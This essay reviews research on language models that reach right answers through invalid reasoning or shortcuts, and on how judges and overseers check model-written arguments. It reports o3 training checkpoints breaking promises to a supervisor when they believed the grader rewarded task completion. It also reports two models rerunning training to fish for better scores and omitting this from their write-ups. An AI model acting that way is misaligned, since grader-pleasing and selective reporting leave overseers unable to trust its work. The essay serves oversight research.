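A majority vote of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) determined which solutions counted as hacks. To validate this panel, Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions, one expert per solution, without seeing the verdict of an earlier automatic judge. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, a modest result given that a judge that never reported a hack would have agreed 65% of the time. The panel flagged 61% of the solutions that the experts labeled as hacks and 17% of those they labeled as clean.

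Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumbered its false alarms, but the reverse can happen when hacks are rare. If 10% of solutions were hacks, a panel with these error rates would flag 0.61 × 10% + 0.17 × 90% ≈ 21% of all solutions, about twice the true figure. The panel's false-alarm rate is probably lower in practice, since the experts' sample contained an unusually large share of suspicious solutions. When the researchers corrected an earlier judge's results for this, their estimates for the three strongest models rose, from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, but a figure as low as 8.2% is still not a safe lower bound.

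The voting rules also favoured the models on the panel. No model judged its own solutions, so a hack by a panel model counted only if both of the other judges reported it. For all other models, two votes out of three were enough. This may partly explain why Gemini had the lowest rate.

Ren and colleagues also instructed models to derive their answers rigorously or admit that they could not. The strictest instruction reduced hacks from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions, and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. Models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both right and free of hacks fell by 3.4 points, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from hacks. Some of the rest came from problems that the models could have solved properly.

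### When guessing and checking is a proof

A hack can be a valid argument. In Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example, the problem gives a 32-digit number *N* and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is *N*. The model took the sixth root of *N*, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied groups of six primes until one group gave *N*. Ren and colleagues object that this shows only that the candidate matches the product. Although the problem's author intended a different method, the match proves the answer, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation.

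The same is true of their introductory example, in which a model solves a quadratic equation by trying numbers. A quadratic has at most two roots, so if two different numbers satisfy it exactly, they are its only roots.

In a chemistry problem, however, the shortcut left a gap in the derivation. The model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, found that the percentage matched and stopped without checking the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). In a similar problem, a model first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Ren and colleagues rightly counted that solution as clean.

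When a model guesses an answer and its check is inconclusive, the argument is invalid and a benchmark's designers can always object. If the check is conclusive, they have grounds to object only when the problem asked for a particular method, or when they want to use the score as evidence of an ability that the search did not require. The search for primes, for example, is enough for someone who just needs the primes, but it shows little about whether the model understands number theory. The prompt in this study did not forbid searching, so a model that searched broke no rule. Designers who want a derivation should ask for one or choose problems that are hard to solve by search.

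A solution without a hack can also be invalid. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step-by-step checker on solutions with right answers. It found errors in 53% of the solutions without hacks and no errors in 15% of the solutions with hacks.

Benchmark authors sometimes leave the same kind of gap. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) published 150 problems with the essential steps of each solution. In their sample problem, a player combines the numbers 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30 to make 6. Each addition or subtraction earns 1 point, each multiplication or division earns 2, and reaching 6 earns 6 more. Their official answer is (78 / 2 / 13) + (91 − 1) / 30, which scores 14, and they call this the maximum without ruling out a higher score. But 30 / ((78 × 2 − 91) / 13) × 1 also equals 6 and scores 15, so a model that gave this better answer would be marked wrong.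 A score of 16 is impossible because it would require using only multiplication and division, which can't remove the factor of 5 in 30.

Zheng and colleagues report that the best model scored 5.8 out of 10 for its answers, while models averaged 4.36 when their steps were graded too. These figures compare a maximum with an average. The best score with steps included was 5.14, so the gap between the best scores is 0.66 points rather than 1.44.

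### Unsupported steps in reading and logic questions

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) tests reasoning about a supplied text, using reading questions and problems from logic exams. A step counts as faithful if the text states or implies it, whether or not it reports what happened inside the model. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

This is almost the same number as in Guo and colleagues' study, but they measured the share of right answers that had sound reasoning, while Pham and colleagues measured the share of flawed traces that reached right answers. Suppose that 10 out of 100 traces are flawed, and that five of those and all 90 sound traces reach the right answer. Half of the flawed traces then reach the right answer, but only five of the 95 right answers, or about 5%, rest on flawed reasoning.

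The 49.5% is also not typical of ordinary use, because the test's 437 traces came from cases where three model judges had disagreed, so that people would label the hard ones. Pham and colleagues also count a step as unfaithful if it brings in outside knowledge, even true knowledge. On the logic problems, where the share was 47.3%, the errors include treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one, which is the "if ... then" version of illicit conversion.

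### Unintended rules in visual puzzles

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for shortcuts in how models solve ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these tasks to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, using a number for each colour, and asked the models to state the rule as well as solve the puzzle.

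o3 produced the right grid on about 76% of tasks, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of the right grids from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended. The figure was 19% for Claude and 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and take the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and gave the right colour.

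Claude's rule is flawed because it treats arbitrary colour codes as quantities, so renumbering the colours could change its answer. It isn't a mistake in deduction, since any small set of examples is compatible with many rules. The comparison with people is also uneven. People saw pictures instead of numbers, and Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers.

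Grading only the answer can also make a model look worse than it is. When given the tasks as images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of them but produced the right grid on only 29.2%. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, which used a model to grade reasoning on the same kind of puzzle, found either a right answer with wrong reasoning or the reverse in 38% of 480 attempts.

A rule that works by accident is less likely to pass more tests. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63% chance on each grid would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. If the best score on complete puzzles was close to 24%, the model must have found a rule that worked consistently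 on some of them. On the others, it may have had the wrong rule or misapplied the right one.

### Do outcome rewards teach guessing?

Developers commonly train reasoning models with outcome rewards. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with right answers more likely. Guo and colleagues argue that this training teaches models to reach right answers by unsound shortcuts, and Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it encourages models to invent facts. Neither group compared the same model before and after such training.

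Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and concluded that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning. They were responding to Yue and colleagues, who had measured Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gets the right answer. Given enough attempts, base models caught up with models trained with outcome rewards. Yue and colleagues inferred that this training only makes a model more reliable at using abilities it already has.

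Wen and colleagues reply that lucky guesses inflate Pass@K. Answers in the AIME, an American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning trace are correct. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B scored clearly higher than the original by this measure at every K up to 1,024.

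They also offer a theoretical explanation. Let α be the probability that a correct trace ends in the right answer, and β the probability that an incorrect one does. The training algorithm, GRPO, gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If α is greater than β, then on average correct traces have a positive advantage and incorrect traces have a negative one, even though nobody has checked the traces.

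Suppose a fifth of the traces are correct, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Correct traces then have an average advantage of 0.97 and incorrect ones −0.24, so training can favour correct reasoning overall. But an incorrect trace that reaches the right answer still has an advantage of 1.18, the same as a correct trace that does.

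Averaging over all incorrect traces also hides the shortcuts that work best. In this example, a shortcut that succeeds 60% of the time does better than the average of 42%, so training will initially reinforce it. If a shortcut is more reliable than a long derivation, training will reinforce the shortcut over the derivation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

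Training also stops correcting the reasoning once every attempt at a problem gets the right answer, because all the rewards are then equal. Most training problems were close to this point after 400 training steps. On these problems, the median share of right answers with correct traces was only about 70%. The exact figure is uncertain because a model with 8 billion parameters graded the traces, but the results suggest that outcome rewards improved the reasoning and still left a substantial share of invalid derivations. Rewarding individual reasoning steps may reduce that share. Pham and colleagues report that adding a step-level signal to training improved accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning.

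Outcome rewards can also penalise valid reasoning if the answer key is wrong or the grader doesn't recognise an equivalent answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and kept only 116. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the original set and 78.7% on the remaining questions. On another benchmark, an automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is equal. These are test questions, but similar mistakes in training data would teach a model to avoid correct solutions.

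### What a computer-checked proof settles

A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Checking the steps therefore doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models using a simple language of this kind in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Each problem in the basic task gives both the premises and the conclusion, so a model can't gain credit by guessing the conclusion. The researchers scored each proof twice, once strictly and once with a more lenient checker that overlooked minor errors of form.

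| Model | Strict | Lenient | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 92% | 99% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 5 |

The best models now write a valid proof almost as often as they find an argument. GPT-4o also shows little difference between the two, but only because it rarely found an argument. These proofs are short, though, and no model solved the hardest tasks in the benchmark. *ProofGap* (2026) found a similar limit in university-level calculus. Given eight attempts, all five general-purpose models filled at least 97% of the shortest gaps in formal proofs, but between 11% and 66% of the long ones. They filled most gaps in proofs about definite and indefinite integrals, yet proved at most 2.5% of the corresponding exercises from start to finish.

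If the checker accepts a complete proof, the proof is valid however the model found it. OpenAI's 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, is an example of a proof found without a checker. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model worked without Lean, whereas Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on it. If someone rewrote OpenAI's proof in Lean and the program accepted it, the derivation would be valid whether the model had found it by insight, by trying thousands of constructions or by recalling something similar. Readers would not have to rely on the rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, but they still wouldn't know whether that summary was faithful or how well the model would do on another problem.

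For the proof to settle the original question, the formal theorem must also match what mathematicians meant. If the Lean version did not require the *n* points to be different, one could put half of them in one place and half in another, one unit away, to get *n*²/4 pairs at unit distance. Lean would accept this argument, but it would not answer the original question.

A formal proof can also assume the hard part instead of proving it. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove that two programs behave the same way. For programs with loops, the model Sol used the rule for reasoning about a loop in 77% of the proofs. Luna and Qwen used it in about 17% and otherwise left every loop inside an assumption. The checker confirms that the conclusion follows from such assumptions, but someone still has to decide whether they are true.

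Partial checking offers weaker protection. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a system that solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and proposed solutions to several conjectures. The conjectures received only limited formalisation, and number theorists later found that some of the solutions were wrong.

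## Judging model-written arguments in oversight

A proof checker can verify a formal proof, but models write most of their arguments in ordinary prose, which it can't check. Suppose an AI agent rewrites part of a bank's payment software and explains why the new version can never pay the same invoice twice. The bank can't test every case, so a person or a second model has to read the explanation and decide whether to approve the change. AI safety researchers call this work oversight, and they worry most about overseers that are less capable than the model that wrote the argument.

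### The argument from oversight

The difference between inference and shortcuts matters to overseers because of an argument with four premises:

1. Overseers will rely on model-written arguments for some conclusions that they cannot check directly.
2. For those conclusions, the argument has to carry the weight that a direct check would otherwise carry.
3. A record of right answers on checkable cases supports the argument only if the same process is at work on the new case and is still valid there.
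4. Right answers alone do not show that the process is the same or that it is still valid.

If all four are true, an overseer must either judge the argument itself or find other evidence about the process behind it.

This kind of reliance has already begun. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that models increasingly give people arguments that those people could not have produced themselves, such as long derivations and audits of long schedules.

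The premise about past records is easier to dispute, since we trust many people and instruments because of their records. But a record, like any other test, supports predictions only about similar cases. The bank's agent may have been right about 300 functions that ordinary tests cover, but its new claim is about two payments arriving at the same instant, which those tests almost never produce. Checkable cases differ from uncheckable ones in at least one respect, and a shortcut may depend on that difference.

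### Whether the process matters when results can be verified

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks the debate about process is mostly unproductive. He told Quanta Magazine that he aims to build models that solve important problems, and that it is more interesting to discuss what they can do than why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell, whose group tested models on visual puzzles, partly agrees. She cites AlphaFold, Google's tool for predicting protein structures, which is useful even though it relies on statistical associations that nobody understands. But she also says researchers want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust a model, including in fields where nobody can easily verify its results.

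Bubeck is right about conclusions that can be checked easily and conclusively. If a model gives the prime factors of a large number, we can multiply them to check the answer, whatever method the model used. The argument from oversight does not apply in such cases because its first premise is false, but it does apply to the bank's software, where a verified result on one payment is little evidence about the next. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told the magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning. This is close to what an overseer needs, and it avoids the dispute about the word "reasoning".

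### Models that learn to please a grader

A good record can also mislead because a model behaves differently when it expects different rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, an automatic process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows their intentions.

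To tell them apart, the researchers used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

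A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of this belief therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The experiment shows that training can make a model more responsive to its grader while its ordinary behaviour gives no sign of the change. It concerned promises and coding style, so it does not show that o3 wrote invalid arguments to please anyone. A model that is more responsive to its grader would have reason to write valid arguments where it expects the grader to notice invalid ones, but elsewhere an invalid argument that convinced the grader would work just as well.

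### Write-ups that leave out the decisive fact

Models' reports on their own research already show how an argument can mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

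Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both write-ups also gave little credit to the earlier work their methods were based on.

If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five such reruns will be about 1.2 points above average even when the method does nothing. A reader who knows only the best score would infer that the method works, and even a careful reading of the write-up would not reveal the number of runs. Epoch AI's researchers had to check each result and read the models' transcripts.

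### Right answers with flawed solutions

Other arguments have flaws that a reader can see on the page. To find out whether models notice them when the answer is right, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a set of 1,001 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. They call it VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". Every solution ends in the expected answer and has one of four flaws:

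- Shuffled reasoning: the steps are out of order, so the solution uses results before deriving them.
- Missing reasoning: the solution leaves out a necessary step.
- Circular reasoning: the solution asserts the answer in academic language without deriving it.
- Missing premises: the solution uses facts that the problem does not state.

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted any grade below 3 as detecting the flaw. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, detected 25.2% of the flawed solutions. DeepSeek R1 detected 53.7% and GPT-5 51.6%. Two models from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, detected 78.9% and 83.4%.

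The controls rule out some simple explanations. The models could solve the problems almost perfectly themselves. They gave full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of sound solutions, so they were not grading at random or rejecting everything. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, they gave full marks to at most 2.6% of solutions. Gemini 3 Flash had written those wrong solutions, and the graders might have recognised its style. When the researchers had it imitate the original solutions more closely, five models still detected between 89% and almost 100% of the errors.

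The right answer may not explain the whole difference, because the wrong solutions also contained other kinds of mistake, such as bad arithmetic and misread questions, which may be easier to notice than a missing line. Isolating the effect of the answer requires changing it while keeping the flaw the same, which Sun and colleagues did in a later experiment.

### The comparison with people

Sun and colleagues also had 195 adults in the United States grade solutions under the same rubric. The adults detected 74.5% of the flawed solutions that had right answers, and they solved 80.8% of the problems themselves. This difference of about six points is much smaller than the differences for models, which Sun and colleagues call a production-evaluation gap.

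The size of the gap is a poor measure of how well a judge evaluates arguments. Claude Fable 5 detected more flaws than people did, but its gap is larger because it also solves nearly every problem. An overseer needs to know what share of bad arguments a judge accepts. That share was higher for GPT-5 than for these participants, and lower for Fable 5.

Even this comparison is uneven, because people graded only solutions to GSM8K's school word problems, whereas the models also graded solutions to harder competition problems, which would probably have lowered people's scores. Each participant also graded only three solutions of each kind and earned a ten-cent bonus for every correct judgement, unlike a tired reviewer forty pages into a report.

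Another objection concerns the flaws themselves. In the strict sense, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if its sentences are out of order or a step is unstated. Of the four kinds of flaw, only missing premises can leave a conclusion that does not follow from the problem. The others are flaws in the derivation, and how severely to penalize them is partly a matter of standards. For example, one shuffled solution calculated how long someone had watched a television series by Thursday before working out the hours for each day, but all the sums were right. GPT-5.4 recalculated every figure, called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks, as many teachers might.

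However, the graders' rubric listed logical leaps among the significant errors and included an example of a solution with its steps out of order, which received 1 out of 3. GPT-5.4 therefore failed to apply a standard it had been given. This is a fault in an overseer, though a milder one than accepting a false conclusion.

A missing step can be more serious than one that is out of order. In another problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops. DeepSeek R1 noted that the solution never used the 15 miles, but assumed that the student had subtracted them "internally" and gave full marks. This is harmless here because anyone can supply 40 − 15 = 25. A judge that fills gaps this way in a difficult proof may miss the step where the proof fails.

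### What probes and patching add

In both examples, the model identified a problem in the solution but, by its own explanation, excused it because the answer was right. Such explanations may not be faithful, so Sun and colleagues also examined the activations of four open models: GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3.

Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to distinguish sound solutions that the model had accepted from flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified about 89% of new examples from these two groups. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, the probe's accuracy fell below 50%. While the model wrote its evaluation, the probe's estimated probability that such a solution was sound rose from about 0.5 to over 0.8. They conclude that the right answer corrupts the model's representation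 of bad reasoning.

A simpler explanation for the result is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, which always matched the soundness of the solution in the training examples. Such a probe would label every accepted solution as sound, including the flawed ones, and become more confident as the verdict approached.

A second kind of probe, trained on all three groups, avoids this problem. It performed near chance overall on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had accepted, but its results varied greatly by kind of flaw. The table compares how often the model and the probe detected each kind.

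| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B's verdict | Probe on its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% |

If both columns describe the same solutions, the probe must have detected at least (84.0 − 22.8) / (100 − 22.8) ≈ 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model accepted. The activations therefore contained information about the disorder that did not affect the verdict. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards confirming the answer. But for their work on open models they also used a shorter prompt, which instructed the model to reject gaps, invalid steps and invented premises but did not mention order. A model could have registered the disorder, followed that prompt and still accepted the solution.

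The patching experiment gives better evidence about the answer's influence. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to each final answer. They recorded the model's activations at the altered answer and copied them into a run on the original solution. The table shows how often the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

| Model | Altered answer in the text | Activations patched in all layers | Activations patched in one layer |
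|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Since the reasoning stayed the same, the answer must have affected these verdicts. But a solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection whatever its reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the right answer had kept the models from noticing the flaw. In one case, GPT-oss-20B first accepted a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After patching, it rejected the solution because the first coefficient should have been 21, not 22, and still did not mention the circularity. Patching sound solutions in the same way would help, because if verdicts on those changed just as often, the models would be checking only the answer.

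Qwen3-4B's result is worrying for a different reason, because it still accepted about half of these solutions even with the wrong answer in the text. A right answer therefore cannot be the only reason for its leniency. These four models are open, but nobody outside the companies that developed Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can repeat the experiment on those two.

### From detection rates to accepted arguments

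An overseer sees only the arguments that a judge accepts and wants to know how many of them are flawed. Let *f* be the share of all arguments that are flawed, *m* the share of flawed arguments that the judge accepts, and *s* the share of sound ones that it accepts. The flawed share of accepted arguments is then

*fm* / (*fm* + (1 − *f*)*s*).

Suppose that 20% of arguments are flawed and that the judge accepts 95% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 arguments, it accepts 760 sound ones. If it also accepts 48% of the flawed arguments, as GPT-5 did, that adds 96, so about 11% of the arguments it accepts are flawed. At Fable 5's rate of 17%, it accepts 34 flawed arguments, or about 4% of those accepted. At o1's rate of 75%, the share is about 16%, close to the 20% that would be flawed with no judge.

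These figures assume that the writer has only one attempt. Suppose instead that a model defending a false claim may submit a new argument after each rejection. If its attempts are independent, a judge that passes 48% of flawed arguments will accept at least one of five with a probability of 1 − 0.52⁵ ≈ 96%. For a judge that passes 17%, the probability is still 61%. A model that learns which flaws the judge misses will do better than these calculations suggest. An overseer should therefore consider how many attempts were rejected as well as read the one that succeeded.

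### Judges that see the answer first

Researchers who test judges often give them the correct answer to the problem. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found that this can make a judge look much better at checking reasoning than it is. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. None of the errors were planted. The lead author used annotations by physicists and two models to decide whether each answer was right and where the first false statement occurred. Of the solutions, 130 had no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

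Eight models judged the solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. The researchers scored each judge on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions it flags and the share of sound ones it passes. The judges' mean score rose from 63.7% to 79.6% when they saw the answer. But a rule that flags every solution with a wrong answer, regardless of the reasoning, would score 88.8%.

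The judges' extra detections came almost entirely from solutions with wrong answers, where they flagged 30 percentage points more. On the 24 solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning, they flagged 8 points fewer. That sample is too small to establish a decline, but it shows no improvement, even though the prompt warned that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave seven of the judges unaltered solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's wrong answer as the official one. On average, the share of solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 81 of 82 solutions when shown the true answer, 69 when shown none and 22 when shown the false one.

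The false answers also led judges to pass solutions in which they had already found errors. In 177 cases, a judge without the answer had identified the exact step where a solution first went wrong. The judges passed 98 of those solutions when given the false answer, compared with two when given the true one.

Conversely, when the researchers paired a sound solution with a false official answer, the share of solutions that judges flagged was 58 percentage points higher than with the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged solutions, the judges invented an error in a middle step of the reasoning to explain why the answers didn't match.

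A judge can reasonably take a trusted answer into account, since a wrong conclusion guarantees a mistake somewhere in the argument. But the trusted answer may itself be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and considered 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. Better judges were also vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 had the highest balanced accuracy without the answer (84.4%), but the false answers cut its flagging rate from 83% to 19%.

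Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained errors. In eight of these, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach that it later dropped. Seven contained a false side remark, and seven had a calculation error that did not affect the result. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answers. That rate, two in 154, is far lower than Guo and colleagues found among olympiad solutions from 2025, although the physics graders did not count an omitted derivation as an error. For these 2026 models on these questions, a right answer usually came with a sound argument.

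In the difficult case, the overseer does not have the right answer, so the relevant figures are those for judges without it. Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of the flawed solutions and passed 96.1% of the sound ones. Since 45% of the solutions contained an error, about 19% of those it passed were flawed. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) examines whether a judge that cannot tell if an answer is right can reliably assess the reasoning behind it. On these questions, the best judges could do so fairly well, but several weaker ones were close to guessing.

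### Hiding the answer

Withholding the official answer from the judge prevents a false one from overriding the judge's reading of the solution, but the judge then catches fewer wrong answers when the official answer is true. Yeadon and colleagues recommend at least testing judges without the official answer, and reporting separately how they do on flawed solutions with right answers.

Hiding the answer does not help if the judge can work it out, as the models did with the school problems that Sun and colleagues used. Yeadon and colleagues tried showing the judge a single step at a time, with the rest of the solution hidden, and balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 63.7% to 61.4%. A judge that decides at every step has more chances to raise a false alarm, which was a particular problem for the weaker models.

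A practical compromise is to ask for a verdict both before and after revealing the correct answer, and to keep both verdicts. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed the answer after a first verdict, the judges newly flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18% of the flawed solutions with right answers. The judges also withdrew some correct objections, which an overseer who keeps the first verdict can still investigate.

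### Asking again with something changed

An overseer can change a detail and ask again instead of asking whether an argument is sound. One easy test of the judge is to swap the official answer. If the judge's verdict on the same reasoning changes, it was not relying on the reasoning alone. The overseer can test the writer in a similar way. The bank could ask its agent whether the guarantee still holds if the software loses its connection halfway through a payment, and choose variants whose answers the bank already knows. Variants on which a suspected shortcut fails are far more informative than extra ordinary cases, for the same reason that diagnostic items are.

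Asking the same model to review its own work is a weaker test. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a specified property, such as an example of a concept or a deliberately flawed explanation, and then asked each model whether its output had that property. Some models agreed with themselves much more than others, but on a collection of medical cases, the more consistent models also repeated more mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across ten models in one field, so it does not show that consistency causes errors. Still, a model's agreement with itself is a poor reason to trust it, because self-review can expose a fault when the model contradicts itself but will miss a misconception that the model applies every time.

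### Smaller checks and formal steps

A reader who cannot verify a whole argument may be able to verify parts of it. Zhang and colleagues formalize this as an exchange in which a person asks for details, checks them and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. They prove an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the model outputs, provided each check has a known chance of exposing the falsehood.

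Spot checks can easily miss an error in a long argument. If one of 20 steps is wrong, checking one step at random finds it 5% of the time, and a reviewer must check 19 different steps to have a 95% chance. Spot checks work much better when each check can expose an error anywhere in the work. For example, Freivalds' test can check a model's claimed product of two large matrices. It multiplies a random column of zeros and ones by the two matrices in turn, multiplies the same column by the claimed product, and compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes five tests with independently chosen columns at most about 3% of the time.

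People also make mistakes while checking. If a reviewer does each check correctly 95% of the time and one failure leads to rejection, a true claim that needs ten checks may have only a 60% chance of acceptance. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with models as reviewers. The answers that passed without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. They also describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each human judge saw one step of an argument. Judgements of the same step varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

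Formal proof checking removes this source of error for any step that someone can translate into a formal language. For the bank, a proof checker could establish that no invoice is paid twice if the database behaves as described. People would still have to judge whether the database does behave that way, and whether the formal definition of "paid twice" matches what the bank means by it.

### Training for checkable arguments

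Developers can also train models to write arguments that a weaker judge can check. In a prover-verifier game, one model learns to write convincing solutions and another learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The first also practises arguing for wrong answers, so that the second learns to resist persuasion. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues found that this method made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. However, accuracy on school mathematics was about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right, a difference they called a "legibility tax".

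Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by using two models. A solver works out the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution to make it easier to check without changing the answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of the problems and the translator on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. The models were small and old, and no people tested whether the rewritten solutions were easier to check.

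The translator writes its argument after another model has chosen the answer, so the argument does not record how that model reached it. This doesn't matter if the overseer only wants to know whether the conclusion follows. A more serious problem is that the judge in this game learns from whether the answers are correct. A circular argument for a right answer therefore counts as a success for the translator, and the judge learns to accept it. Sun and colleagues found this same habit in existing models.

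The same problem affects some judges trained to grade individual steps. To avoid labelling every step by hand, developers often let a model finish the solution from a given step many times and use the share of right answers as the step's score. A strong model can repair a bad step and still reach the right answer, so the bad step gets a high score. Sun and colleagues suggest this is one reason Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a judge of this type, detected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right ones.

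Training on experts' assessments of the reasoning is more direct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) used scores from mathematicians to train one model to grade proofs and a second to assess the first model's criticisms. Training the first model with the second's feedback raised the average quality of its criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades remained as accurate as before. Since the second model also measured this improvement, some of the gain may come from criticisms that it scores too highly.

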